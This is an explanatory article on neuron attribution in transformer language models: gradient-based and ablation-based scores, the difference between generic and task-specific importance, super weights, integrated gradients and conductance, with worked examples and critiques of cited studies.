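# Generic importance and task-specific causality in neuron attribution

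## Neurons, attribution scores and how rankings are tested

Neuron attribution techniques try to identify which of the small units, or neurons, in a neural network contribute to a particular output. Each technique scores every neuron and ranks the neurons by score. Researchers use the ranking to look for the few neurons behind a behaviour, such as refusing a dangerous request or making a verb agree with its subject, and then switch those neurons off or amplify them to see what happens. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a trained network computes by examining its internal parts. Two techniques can produce quite different rankings for the same network and behaviour, so it matters what each score measures and how researchers test it.

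### Where the neurons are

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. A stack of layers then revises the vector at each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the *residual stream*. It is simply the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far. Each layer contains an attention block followed by an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron; many papers write FFN, for feed-forward network), and each block reads from the stream and adds its result back in:

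$$x^{(l+1)} = x^{(l)} + \text{attention}^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}$$

The equation leaves out some rescaling steps, as most work on the subject does. Attention blocks move information between token positions. MLP blocks contain the neurons and process each position separately.

In the gated kind of MLP block that most recent models use, every neuron $n$ has two weight vectors for reading, $g_n$ and $u_n$. The block takes the dot product of each with the incoming vector $x$ and multiplies the results:

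$$a_n = \sigma(g_n \cdot x)\,(u_n \cdot x)$$

Here $\sigma$ is a smooth function that stays near zero for strongly negative inputs and passes large positive ones through almost unchanged, so the first factor acts as a gate on the second. The product $a_n$ is the neuron's *activation*. The output projection (or down-projection) matrix holds one more vector per neuron, $w_n$, and the block adds the sum of $a_n w_n$ over all neurons to the residual stream. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron as a pair of weights, one that detects a pattern and one that writes something in response.

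Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, describe a neuron in Gemma 2B, a small Google model, whose effect depends on the sign of its activation. When neuron 2069 of layer 13 has a positive activation, its output vector pushes the model toward plural verb forms and away from singular ones. When the activation is negative, the same vector pushes the other way. This neuron contributes more than any other neuron in its layer to the choice of verb form.

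A neuron here is one coordinate of the hidden activation just before the output projection. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, use the word more broadly for any single output dimension of any component, which gives a layer of BERT, an older language model, 768 neurons. A practical reason for the narrower definition is that it can take far fewer units to account for a model's behavior. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the units responsible for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B and needed about a hundred times fewer when they counted before the output projection rather than after it. They guess that this is because the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately before the projection, so those coordinates mean something individually. The coordinates of the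 residual stream are not special in this way, because one could rotate the whole stream, along with the matrices that touch it, without changing the model's behavior.

In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) count 350,208 neurons in Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model with 36 layers of 9,728 neurons each. Pythia-1b, which is often used in this research because its developers published checkpoints from throughout training, has 131,072 neurons in 16 layers of 8,192. Each neuron also has a new activation at every token position. Arora and colleagues treat the same neuron at two positions as two separate units. Counted this way, Qwen3-4B has about seven million units for a 20-token prompt.

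### Logits and the task metric

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final residual-stream vector by an *unembedding* matrix to get one number, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token, and a token with a higher logit is more probable.

Take the prompt "The keys on the table". A model that has learned English agreement should give "are" a higher logit than "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. To study that behaviour one needs a single number that stands for it, the *task metric*, and the usual choice is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one:

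$$m = z_{\text{are}} - z_{\text{is}}$$

Suppose the two logits are 15.1 and 12.0, so $m$ is 3.1. Setting one neuron's activation to zero and rerunning the prompt changes the logits to 14.2 and 12.4, so $m$ falls to 1.8. The neuron was therefore responsible for 1.3 of the model's preference for "are". Zeroing a neuron that raised both verbs' logits equally would leave $m$ unchanged.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, use almost the same sentence, "The keys to the cabinet". They subtract log probabilities instead of logits, which gives the same number because softmax divides both probabilities by the same total, and the total cancels. For the fully trained Pythia-1b, the metric averages 3.48 over their test sentences, which corresponds to odds of roughly 32 to 1 for the right verb. Their sentences come in pairs, one with "key"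 and one with "keys". The second sentence in each pair is a *counterfactual prompt*, a minimally changed prompt for which the right answer is different. Many scoring methods compare a neuron's activations on the two prompts.

Some behaviours, such as refusal, involve more than a choice between two words. To measure refusal, Liu and colleagues average the logits of a few tokens that tend to open a refusal ("I", "Sorry") and subtract the average for tokens that tend to open a compliant answer ("Sure", "Here"). The sign of this difference matched what the model went on to write for 94–100% of harmful prompts in three model families, so it seems a fair proxy for the decision to refuse. But the neuron ranking depends on which tokens are chosen. When they used an entirely different refusal token, the new top 50 neurons overlapped with the old top 50 by only 30%. Liu and colleagues regard this as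 the method working properly, since a different token defines a different quantity to explain. Any ranking of neurons for refusal is therefore specific to the metric and prompts used.

A neuron can affect the metric by two routes. The vector it writes stays in the residual stream until the end, where the unembedding matrix converts it directly into small increases in some logits and decreases in others. Later blocks also read the stream, so the vector can change what they write. Some neurons have only this second route. The agreement mechanism that Yao and colleagues isolated in Pythia-1b has ten neurons at the position of the subject noun, one attention head that carries the noun's grammatical number forward, and eight neurons at the last position, where the model predicts the verb. The first ten write to the residual stream at the noun's position, so they can affect the verb's logits only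 through attention.

### From scores to a test

A *forward pass* runs the model once from prompt to logits, computing every activation along the way. A *backward pass* starts from the task metric and applies the chain rule through the same computation in reverse. It produces the gradient, which contains each neuron's $\partial m / \partial a_n$, the rate at which the metric would change if that neuron's activation rose very slightly.

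An *attribution score* is a number that represents a neuron's contribution to the task metric. Some methods compute it from gradients, while others change the neuron and run the model again. For most signed scores, a positive value means that the neuron supports the right answer, and a negative value means that it works against that answer. Researchers normally average scores over a set of prompts, because the score from any one prompt may reflect quirks of that prompt.

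What happens next is much the same across the literature: score every neuron, sort them, take the first $k$ (*top-k selection*), ablate those neurons, and measure the damage to the task metric. To *ablate* a neuron is to overwrite its activation, with zero or with an average value for instance. Yao and colleagues scored the MLP neurons of Pythia-1b with a gradient method on 400 sentence pairs and sorted them from the most positive score down. (Sorting by absolute size would have brought in neurons that favour the wrong verb, and ablating those raises the metric.) They then replaced the activations of the top $k$ with their averages and measured, on 192 other pairs, what fraction of the metric had gone:

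$$\text{necessity} = \frac{m_{\text{before}} - m_{\text{after}}}{m_{\text{before}}}$$

For their final circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head, the metric fell from 3.48 to 0.76, a necessity of 78%. They had added a few neurons by hand and pruned others that made little difference, so this isn't quite a result about a raw top-k list.

Arora and colleagues also run the test in reverse, keeping the top $k$ neurons intact and ablating all the rest to see whether those $k$ neurons are enough to produce the behaviour. On subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons came close to a perfect result by both this measure and the usual one, which ablates the selected neurons.

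The effect of ablating neurons is hard to interpret without a baseline. When Liu and colleagues ablated the top 50 neurons for refusal in Qwen3-4B, the refusal metric dropped by 64%, while ablating 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2%. The effect therefore depends on which neurons in those layers are ablated. However, they measured the 64% drop on the same 16 prompts they used to rank the neurons. The drop on 200 new harmful prompts was 56.6%, which is the better figure to use.

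The result also depends heavily on $k$. On those 200 prompts, ablating the top 10 neurons lowered the metric by 1.8%, ablating 20 lowered it by 39.7%, and ablating 200 lowered it by 71.3%. Testing only the top 10 would have made the ranking look nearly worthless. When a paper compares two methods at a single value of $k$, the winner could well be different at another value.

Top-k selection also assumes that the effects of separate neurons roughly add up. If they do, the neurons with the highest individual scores make the most damaging group to ablate. Liu and colleagues checked pairs of top neurons in Qwen3-4B and found that, where the individual effects were large enough to measure, the joint effect differed from their sum by about 2% on average. They also studied whether the smaller Qwen3.5-2B corrects a false statement in the prompt. Two neurons that changed its answer on one and two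 prompts respectively when ablated alone changed it on five when ablated together. Scores computed one neuron at a time cannot capture this interaction. Searching directly for the best group is impractical because it means trying every combination, which Sajjad and colleagues note is an NP-hard problem. Existing alternatives, including top-k selection, are all approximations, but ablating the selected neurons together at least shows how well the selection worked.

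### Why not test every neuron?

The direct way to learn how a neuron affects the metric is to change its activation, run the model and measure the result. This takes one forward pass per neuron per prompt, or 5.6 million passes for Qwen3-4B with a modest set of 16 prompts. At an assumed hundred passes per second, that is nearly 16 hours, or about 13 days if each of 20 token positions is tested separately. These figures cover only one behaviour in a model that is small by present standards. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, note that the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of components and can be prohibitive for the largest models.

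Gradients avoid this because a single backward pass computes a derivative for every neuron. The pass starts at the single number $m$ and works back through the layers, reusing at each layer what it has already computed for the layers above. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda used this to estimate the effect of replacing each activation with its value from a counterfactual prompt, which takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all the activations together. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also uses gradient-based scores, because a separate run for each component would take too much compute.

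The savings come with a loss of accuracy, because a gradient is a local slope and ablating a neuron is not a small change. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) explains the error in terms of curvature. If the metric curves between the neuron's present value and its new one, a straight-line estimate is wrong, sometimes by a lot. Some methods reduce the error by averaging gradients taken at several points, which in the experiments of Arora and colleagues meant ten backward passes instead of one. Backward passes also take more memory, about three times as much by Liu and colleagues' estimate.

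In practice, researchers rank all the neurons with a score that takes little compute, then run actual interventions only on the top few dozen or few hundred. Yao and colleagues call their attribution method a "hypothesis generator", and I think most people in the field would accept that description of their own methods.

Liu and colleagues proposed *perturbation probing*, a way to score neurons without gradients. The method runs the model on a prompt and on an altered version of it, then measures the change in each neuron's activation. It multiplies that change by a fixed number, taken from the model's weights, for how strongly the neuron writes toward the task metric. Ranking takes only two forward passes per prompt, and testing the selected neurons takes roughly 150 more in total. In April 2026 they claimed that gradient methods find neurons that are important whatever the task, while perturbation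 probing finds the neurons that are causal for the target behaviour. They added that which method does better on a given model depends on the model family.

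## Importance for every task and importance for one task

The labels that Liu and colleagues use, "generically important" and "task-specifically causal", both describe what a neuron does across several tasks, so evidence from a single behaviour is too little to support either. What one needs is a table with a row for each neuron and a column for each task, where each entry is the drop in the task metric after ablating that neuron. Call the entry for neuron $n$ and task $t$ $D_{n,t}$. Here is an invented example:

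| Neuron | Drop on task 1 | Drop on task 2 | Drop on task 3 | Drop on task 1 minus mean drop on the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The simplest measure of generic importance is the mean of a neuron's row, which is 2 for A, 0.67 for B and 1.33 for C. The last column measures task-specific causality for task 1. For any task $t$ in a table of $T$ tasks, the formula is

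$$s_{n,t} = D_{n,t} - \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{u \neq t} D_{n,u}$$

The three neurons tie on task 1, and more careful measurement would not separate them, because ablating any one of them really does lower the task 1 metric by 2. The other columns are needed to see that A damages every task and B damages only task 1. An effect measured on one task therefore cannot establish specificity, whichever method measured it. This is easy to forget with interventions because they do establish causation. Ablation can show that a neuron is a cause of refusal, but an experiment that measures only refusal gives no evidence that the neuron's effect is specific to refusal.

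A neuron can also be important for every task and especially important for one. A neuron with drops of 5, 2 and 2 scores 3 for specificity to task 1, which is higher than B's score, even though ablating it damages all three tasks. Someone who wanted to switch off one behaviour and leave the rest alone would still prefer B. The specificity score is therefore hard to interpret without the drops on all three tasks.

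Comparing drops across tasks also requires a common scale. A loss of 2 logits reduces a metric that started at 2 to zero, but reduces one that started at 12 by only a sixth. Dividing each drop by the metric's starting value helps. Many papers use accuracy instead, but accuracy can fall much further on some tests than on others.

### Super weights

The clearest known case of generic importance is a single weight within a neuron of Llama-7B, a model with about seven billion weights. When Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set this weight to zero in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, the model could no longer write coherent text. They call such a weight a *super weight*. It is at position [3968, 7003] in the output projection of layer 2, which makes it the entry of neuron 7003's output vector $w_n$ that controls how strongly the neuron writes to dimension 3968 of the residual stream.

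Yu and colleagues tested the model on seven benchmarks before and after, which gives one row of real data for an effect table. The before and after scores in the table below are theirs. The last column is calculated from those scores and the score expected from guessing.

| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Guessing | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 73.5% | 0.5% | about 0% | 99% |
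| ARC Challenge (science questions) | 41.8% | 19.8% | 25% | all |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 56.9% | 30.7% | 25% | 82% |
| SciQ (science questions) | 94.6% | 39.4% | 25% | 79% |
| ARC Easy (science questions) | 75.3% | 39.6% | 25% | 71% |
| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 70.0% | 56.1% | 50% | 69% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 78.7% | 59.9% | 50% | 65% |

Removing the super weight lowered average accuracy by 35 points, while removing 7,000 other large weights, some of them larger than the super weight, lowered it by less than one point. Yu and colleagues say that removing the super weight reduces accuracy to the level of guessing. That is a little too strong, since accuracy dropped seriously on every benchmark but stayed well above guessing on several.

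Applying the formula directly to the raw drops would still be misleading. Accuracy falls by 73 points on LAMBADA and by an average of 29 on the other six benchmarks, so the super weight appears to have a specificity of 44 points for LAMBADA. Much of that difference arises because LAMBADA has no answer choices to guess from, so its accuracy can fall to zero, while guessing on PIQA still scores about 50%. If each drop is measured as a share of above-chance accuracy, the difference shrinks to about 21 points.

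The mechanism explains why the damage is so broad. Neuron 7003 has an unusually large activation, which the super weight multiplies into an enormous value in one dimension of the residual stream. That value persists through all the later layers, at the same size and token position whatever the prompt. When Yu and colleagues removed the super weight but restored the enormous value by hand, the model recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy. The rest of the damage presumably comes from the weight's effect at other token positions.

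Without the super weight, the model shifts probability toward very common words and punctuation. On average over 500 prompts, "the" became about twice as probable and the comma about ten times as probable. For the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. With the weight removed, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

This example also shows how a logit difference can hide generic importance. If an ablation lowered the logits for "cold" and "hot" equally, so that the model answered "the" instead, the difference between them would not change. A neuron that every fluent sentence depends on could therefore have zeros across its row. An extra column for how well the model predicts ordinary text would reveal the neuron's importance.

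*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) confirmed part of this picture. Zeroing super weights at the published positions made text prediction collapse in all five models tested. In OLMo-1B, a small open model, removing two weights raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 13 to nearly 48,000. Yu and colleagues had located their super weights from a single prompt, so Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 passages through OLMo-1B and found that the same nine weight positions produced the largest activation spikes every time.

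In five other models, including versions of Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, Subramanian and colleagues removed the two largest output-projection weights and saw no effect. They conclude that the phenomenon does not apply to all language models. I don't think the experiment fully supports that, because they chose weights by size, while Yu and colleagues found super weights by tracing activation spikes. The super weight in Llama-7B is not its largest weight, so a search by size could easily miss one. The result shows that size is a poor guide to a weight's importance, but it doesn't settle whether those five models have super weights.

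Generic importance also appears in units larger than neurons. *Mixture-of-experts* models replace each MLP block with many smaller ones, called experts, and send each token through only a few. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small group of experts is pivotal to the forward pass.

### The specificity gap

Researchers usually ablate neurons in sets, so they need a version of the comparison for sets. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the accuracy that the model loses on task $A$ when one ablates the top neurons for task $B$. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* defines the *specificity gap* for task $A$ as

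$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

If ablating the top neurons for addition costs 60 points of accuracy on addition, and ablating other tasks' top neurons costs 10 points on average, the gap is 50 points. A gap near zero means that other tasks' neurons do just as much damage. (For sets of neurons, the measured gap averaged 27 to 29 points, depending on the attribution method.)

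Every term in the formula is a drop on the same task, which removes the problem of comparing LAMBADA with PIQA. However, the gap is a different comparison from the one in the table of neurons A, B and C. There, the neuron stayed fixed and the task varied. Here the task stays fixed and the set of neurons varies. For a single task the two comparisons can disagree badly, as in this invented case:

| Neurons ablated | Drop on task 1 | Drop on task 2 | Drop on task 3 |
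|---|---|---|---|
| Top neurons for task 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Top neurons for task 2 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Top neurons for task 3 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

The specificity gap for task 1 is 60 points, even though its top neurons destroy every task. The gaps for tasks 2 and 3 are only 30 points each, even though their top neurons damage no other task. Comparing along the rows gives more sensible scores of 0, 60 and 60. Both comparisons average 40 over the three tasks, and the two averages are equal in any such table. The average gap is therefore a reasonable summary of how specific a method's rankings are, but a claim about one behaviour also requires the row comparison.

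### What specificity is not

Necessity is the property that people most often mistake for specificity. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* builds a random baseline into its formula:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{random set ablated}} - \text{acc}_{\text{own set ablated}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{intact}}}$$

The random set has the same size and the same mix of unit types as the task's own set. Comparing the two sets doesn't rule out generic importance. Most random neurons matter little to any task, so a set of neurons like A would matter more than the random control on every task. To test specificity, the control has to be a set that some other task depends on.

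A high attribution score does not even guarantee that a neuron is necessary for the task. One of the paper's tasks is indirect object identification, where the model is given a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Ablating the top neurons for this task left accuracy unchanged. The original study of this behaviour, which used the older model GPT-2 Small, explained it with attention heads alone, so perhaps the neurons contribute little. Or they may raise the logit of "Mary", but never by enough to determine the answer.

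Generic neurons tend to score well on *sufficiency*, the test that ablates everything except the chosen neurons. A model reduced to neurons like B would probably fail at task 1, because task 1 also depends on what every other task depends on. Adding neurons like A would help, so a set selected for sufficiency will probably contain both kinds.

*Consistency* is the extent to which the same neurons recur across examples of a task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measures it as the average share of an example's top units that are also top units for at least half of the other examples. With the top 10% of units from each example, the median was about 4% for neurons and 78–89% for attention heads and whole MLP blocks. High consistency is not evidence of specificity, because a neuron that every prompt depends on will recur in every example of every task. It also doesn't guarantee necessity, since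 on a Boolean logic task the sets of heads and blocks were highly consistent, but ablating them did little more harm than ablating a random set.

A neuron might fire only on harmful requests and still have no influence on refusal. Its output vector may point in a direction that no later layer uses, or its activation may reflect a decision that other neurons have already made. Liu and colleagues similarly point out that altering a prompt changes the activations of many neurons, and that the size of a neuron's change does not by itself show that the neuron affects the metric. Conversely, a neuron with the same activation on every prompt could affect only verb agreement, if its output vector makes "are" more likely relative to "is" and does little else.

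### Shared neurons

Neuron C, which matters to two tasks out of three, is harder to classify. A real example is ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, which contain science questions from the same benchmark. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, they were the one clear exception to the finding that different tasks' neuron sets hardly overlap. Suppose that ablating either set lowers the ARC Easy score by 50 points, while ablating the set for any of four unrelated tasks lowers it by 5. The specificity gap for ARC Easy is then 36 points, but it would be 45 without ARC Challenge among the comparison tasks. Both numbers are correct, because the shared neurons are specific to answering science questions rather than to ARC Easy.

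Overlap between two tasks can also come from generic importance. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* discusses an earlier result by Merullo and colleagues, who found that two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, indirect object identification and a question about coloured objects, shared 78% of their attention heads. They took this as evidence that the model uses the same algorithm for both, but heads that every task depends on would produce the same overlap. Neurons A and C have identical drops on tasks 1 and 2, so an unrelated third task is needed to tell them apart.

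Whether a neuron looks important for every task or only for one can also depend on what value replaces its activation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on nearly every prompt, which later layers rely on, and 12 when the subject of a sentence is plural. Setting it to zero damages every task, so it looks like neuron A. Replacing its activation with the value from a counterfactual prompt changes 12 to 10 on verb agreement, and the metric falls. On the other tasks, the two prompts give the same activation, so the replacement has no effect and the neuron looks like B. Both results are correct, because the first measures the effect of removing the neuron and the second measures the effect of changing the information it carries. An effect table therefore has to state what value replaced the activation.

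Philosophers of science have a related distinction between a background condition and a specific cause. The usual illustration is a radio. The power switch has to be on for any station to play, but it has no say in which station plays. The tuning dial does. Both are causes of the music, and the dial is the more specific one because its different positions produce different results. James Woodward made this idea part of his theory of causal explanation. Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, turned it into a number, the mutual information between a cause $X$ that an experimenter sets and its effect $Y$:

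$$I(\hat{X};Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(\hat{x})\,p(y \mid \hat{x})\,\log_2 \frac{p(y \mid \hat{x})}{p(y)}$$

The hat marks a value set by intervention. When the radio is on and the dial selects one of four stations with equal probability, the measure equals 2 bits. A switch with two positions gives at most 1 bit. The imaginary neuron can be quite specific by this measure, since changing it from 10 to 12 changes the verb, but it is still generic by the effect table under zero ablation. Both can be true because philosophers use "specific" in two senses, one for a cause with many values that lead to many different results, and the other for a cause that has one effect and no others. The specificity gap is closer to the second sense.

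Griffiths and colleagues also show that their measure has no definite value until someone chooses a probability for each state of the cause. If the dial is on one station 97% of the time and on each of the others 1% of the time, the same radio scores only about 0.24 bits. For a neuron, one would have to decide how often to set it to 10, 12 or any other value. In normal use, it might never take the value zero.

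The effect table also depends on which tasks are chosen. Neuron C's specificity score for task 1 is 0 if the only comparison is task 2, but 2 if the only comparison is task 3. If there are nine comparison tasks and C affects only one of them, the score is 1.78. A researcher could make almost any neuron look specific by adding unrelated tasks, or generic by choosing tasks similar to the original. Three of the six tasks in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* are multiple-choice, so a neuron that handled that format could look fairly generic there and quite specific in a collection with only one such task. Publishing the whole table lets readers check whether the result holds when they remove a column or give it less weight.

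## What gradient scores measure

A gradient score estimates one column of an effect table, the effects of ablating each neuron on one task, without ablating any of them. The common scores differ in where they compute the gradient and what they multiply it by. These two choices determine which ablation the score approximates, if any.

### The plain gradient

The simplest score is the gradient itself, $\partial m / \partial a_n$. *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2023) describes a gradient as the best linear approximation of a function near a point.

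Because a neuron adds $a_n w_n$ to the residual stream $r$, the chain rule splits its gradient into two factors:

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_n} = w_n \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial r}$$

The output vector $w_n$ is a fixed part of the model. The other factor, how fast the metric changes as the stream moves in each direction, depends on both the prompt and the metric.

This score does not include the neuron's activation. A neuron with an activation of zero can have a large gradient, even though ablating it to zero would change nothing. The gradient's sign can also be misleading. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) gives the example of a hidden unit that computes $-x$ and an output that copies it. For an input of 1 the output is −1, so the unit has lowered the output, but its gradient is +1. The same can happen in language models, because gated neurons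 often have negative activations. For example, neuron 2069 in Gemma 2B has a negative activation when it favours singular verbs.

### Gradient times activation

Multiplying the gradient by the activation fixes both problems:

$$S_n = a_n \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_n}$$

A Taylor expansion shows what this product estimates. Write $m(a)$ for the metric as a function of one neuron's activation, with the prompt unchanged and the later layers free to respond. For a change of $\delta$,

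$$m(a+\delta) = m(a) + \delta\, m'(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2 m''(a) + \dots$$

Ablating the neuron to zero means setting $\delta = -a$. Substituting this and rearranging gives the drop in the metric:

$$m(a) - m(0) = a\,m'(a) - \tfrac{1}{2}a^2 m''(a) + \dots$$

The first term on the right is gradient times activation, so the score is a first-order estimate of the effect of zero ablation. The estimate is exact when the metric is linear in the activation. Otherwise, the leading error grows with the square of the activation, which makes the estimate least reliable for the neurons with the largest activations. The same derivation gives $(a - \bar a)\,m'(a)$ for ablation to an average $\bar a$. Attribution patching uses this formula with the activation from a counterfactual prompt in place of $\bar a$.

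Dhamdhere and colleagues compared several scores with ablation on Inception, an image classifier. Their units were filters, each a group of neurons that detect the same pattern at different places in the image. For each of 100 images, they removed the top ten filters one at a time. Gradient times activation had a correlation of 0.92 with the measured drops, compared with 0.07 for activation alone. They thought the test favoured gradient times activation unfairly, since removing one filter at a time is much like computing a gradient. The Taylor expansion confirms this similarity, but the test is unfair only if the score is meant to measure something other than the effect of ablation.

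### How straight is the line?

Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, tested whether a model's output is close to linear in a neuron's activation. They used seven models: two sizes of BERT, Llama 2 7B and 70B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B. The prompts asked for facts with one-token answers, such as the capital of Japan. For each prompt, they picked neurons at random, shifted each one's activation by up to 10 in either direction in steps of 0.2, and recorded the probability of the right answer at every step.

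A neuron counted as linear if the shift and the probability had a correlation of at least 0.95 for shifts of up to 2. By this standard, 92–97% of neurons were linear in six of the models, but only 65% were in Qwen2.5 7B. First-order scores may therefore be less accurate in that model, which could help explain why gradients do badly on Qwen in a comparison between model families.

The test is weaker than those percentages suggest. Suppose shifting a neuron's activation by $s$ changes the output by $s + 0.3s^2$. Over the range from −2 to 2, this curve's correlation with a straight line is just over 0.95, so the neuron counts as linear. If its activation is 2, the gradient predicts that zeroing it will lower the output by 2, but the output actually falls by 0.8.

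The neurons were also a random sample, and most neurons hardly affect the output. Zhao and colleagues suggest that larger models look more linear because each neuron has less influence. Top-ranked neurons have unusually large influence, so one would expect them to show the most curvature. The output was a probability rather than a logit difference, so the percentages don't carry over directly to the usual task metric.

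Zhao and colleagues then compared the measured slopes with ordinary gradients from a backward pass. The sizes matched well, with an average correlation of 0.96, but the signs often did not. In the smaller BERT, the correlation between slope and gradient was −0.89, and multiplying each gradient by the sign of the neuron's activation raised it to 0.9998. The sign mismatch can't be a real property of the network, because for a small enough shift the slope of a smooth function is its gradient, including the sign. Zhao and colleagues also treat the two as the same quantity when they use a Taylor expansion to explain linearity. The mismatch probably comes from how the experiment defined a shift. For example, the signs would flip this way if a "positive" shift made a negative activation more negative.

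They also shifted many random neurons at once, by up to 0.5 each, and predicted the combined effect by adding the separate estimates. Even with 4,096 neurons, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was at least 0.7. This partly supports the assumption behind top-k selection that effects roughly add, though these shifts are much milder than ablation.

### Saturation

A neuron can be essential to an output and still have a gradient of zero. This happens under *saturation*, when the output depends on the neuron but doesn't respond to small changes in it. Dhamdhere and colleagues give an example with an input $x = 1$, a hidden unit $y = 2x$ and an output $z = \min(y, 1)$. (The paper prints max instead of min, but only min fits the values it reports.) Here $y$ is 2, well above the ceiling of 1, so a small change in $y$ doesn't affect $z$. Both the gradient and gradient times activation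 are therefore zero, but setting $y$ to zero lowers $z$ from 1 to 0.

A threshold can cause the opposite error. If $z = \max(y - 1, 0)$ and $y = 1.1$, the output is 0.1 and the gradient is 1. Gradient times activation is 1.1, eleven times the effect of zeroing the unit.

Probabilities saturate too. When the model gives the right token a probability of 0.999, the derivative of that probability with respect to the token's logit is $0.999 \times 0.001$, or about 0.001, so every neuron's gradient shrinks. Using a logit difference as the metric avoids this saturation but not saturation inside the network.

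### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced *integrated gradients* in 2017 to score inputs such as pixels. Applied to a neuron's activation, the method averages the gradient along a path from a reference value $a'$ to the actual value $a$ and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

$$\text{IG}_n = (a - a') \int_0^1 m'\big(a' + \alpha(a - a')\big)\, d\alpha$$

In the saturation example, $y$ moves from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the correct effect.

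When only one neuron moves, the integral equals $m(a) - m(a')$ by the fundamental theorem of calculus, which is exactly the effect we would measure by ablating the neuron to $a'$. But giving each neuron its own path would take more compute than ablating it. Arora and colleagues score a large set of neurons with ten backward passes, which requires moving many neurons along the path together. Each neuron then gets a share of their joint effect.

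That share can differ from the effect of ablating the neuron alone. For example, if two neurons each have an activation of 1 and the output is $\min(y_1 + y_2, 1)$, ablating either one leaves the output at 1, so each has an individual effect of zero. Ablating both lowers the output to 0. If both activations increase together from 0 to 1, the gradient is again 1 for half the path, so each neuron scores 0.5. This score is more useful for choosing a group of neurons to ablate, because ablating neurons one at a time would miss both.

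The shares add up to the total change in the metric, a property called *completeness*. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only methods based on paths satisfy completeness together with a few similar axioms. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) showed in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* that this claim is false as stated. The claim relied on a theorem about dividing costs among customers, which assumes that more demand never lowers the total cost, but increasing a network's input can lower its output. They repaired the result by adding another axiom. The axioms are still reasonable requirements, but they can't determine which score finds the right neurons in a language model.

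Integrated gradients also take a lot of computation. The gradient can fluctuate sharply along the path, so averaging it over only a few points gives a noisy result. Lundstrom and colleagues say the usual recommendation is 20 to 300 gradient evaluations, well above the ten that Arora and colleagues used. On Llama 2 7B, Zhao and colleagues timed integrated gradients at 19.3 seconds and a plain gradient at 0.15 seconds.

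The result also depends on the reference. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that a black reference image gives every black pixel a score of zero, even if those pixels form the object in the picture, such as a blackbird. Similarly, a zero reference gives an inactive neuron a score of zero, even if its inactivity matters. A reference from a counterfactual prompt gives a score of zero to any neuron with the same activation on both prompts.

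### Conductance

Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed *conductance*, which moves the model's input along the path instead of the neuron. For text, the token vectors move gradually from a reference, such as all zeros, to those of the actual prompt, and every neuron responds as it normally would. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, proved that the original formula simplifies to

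$$\text{Cond}_n = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_n}\,\frac{d a_n}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

In practice one divides the path into steps, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in the neuron's activation, and adds up the results. The total measures how much of the metric's change from the reference input to the real one passes through the neuron.

Arora and colleagues call conductance arguably the most principled way to apply integrated gradients inside a network. They note that recent benchmarks use a slightly different score, which multiplies the average gradient over the path by the neuron's total change in activation. The two scores are equal if the activation changes at a constant rate. But suppose the activation rises from 0 to 3 and falls back to 0, with a gradient of 1 on the way up and 0 on the way down. Conductance is then 3 and the benchmark score is 0. Conductance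 can therefore be large even when zeroing the neuron on the real prompt has no effect, because its activation there is already 0.

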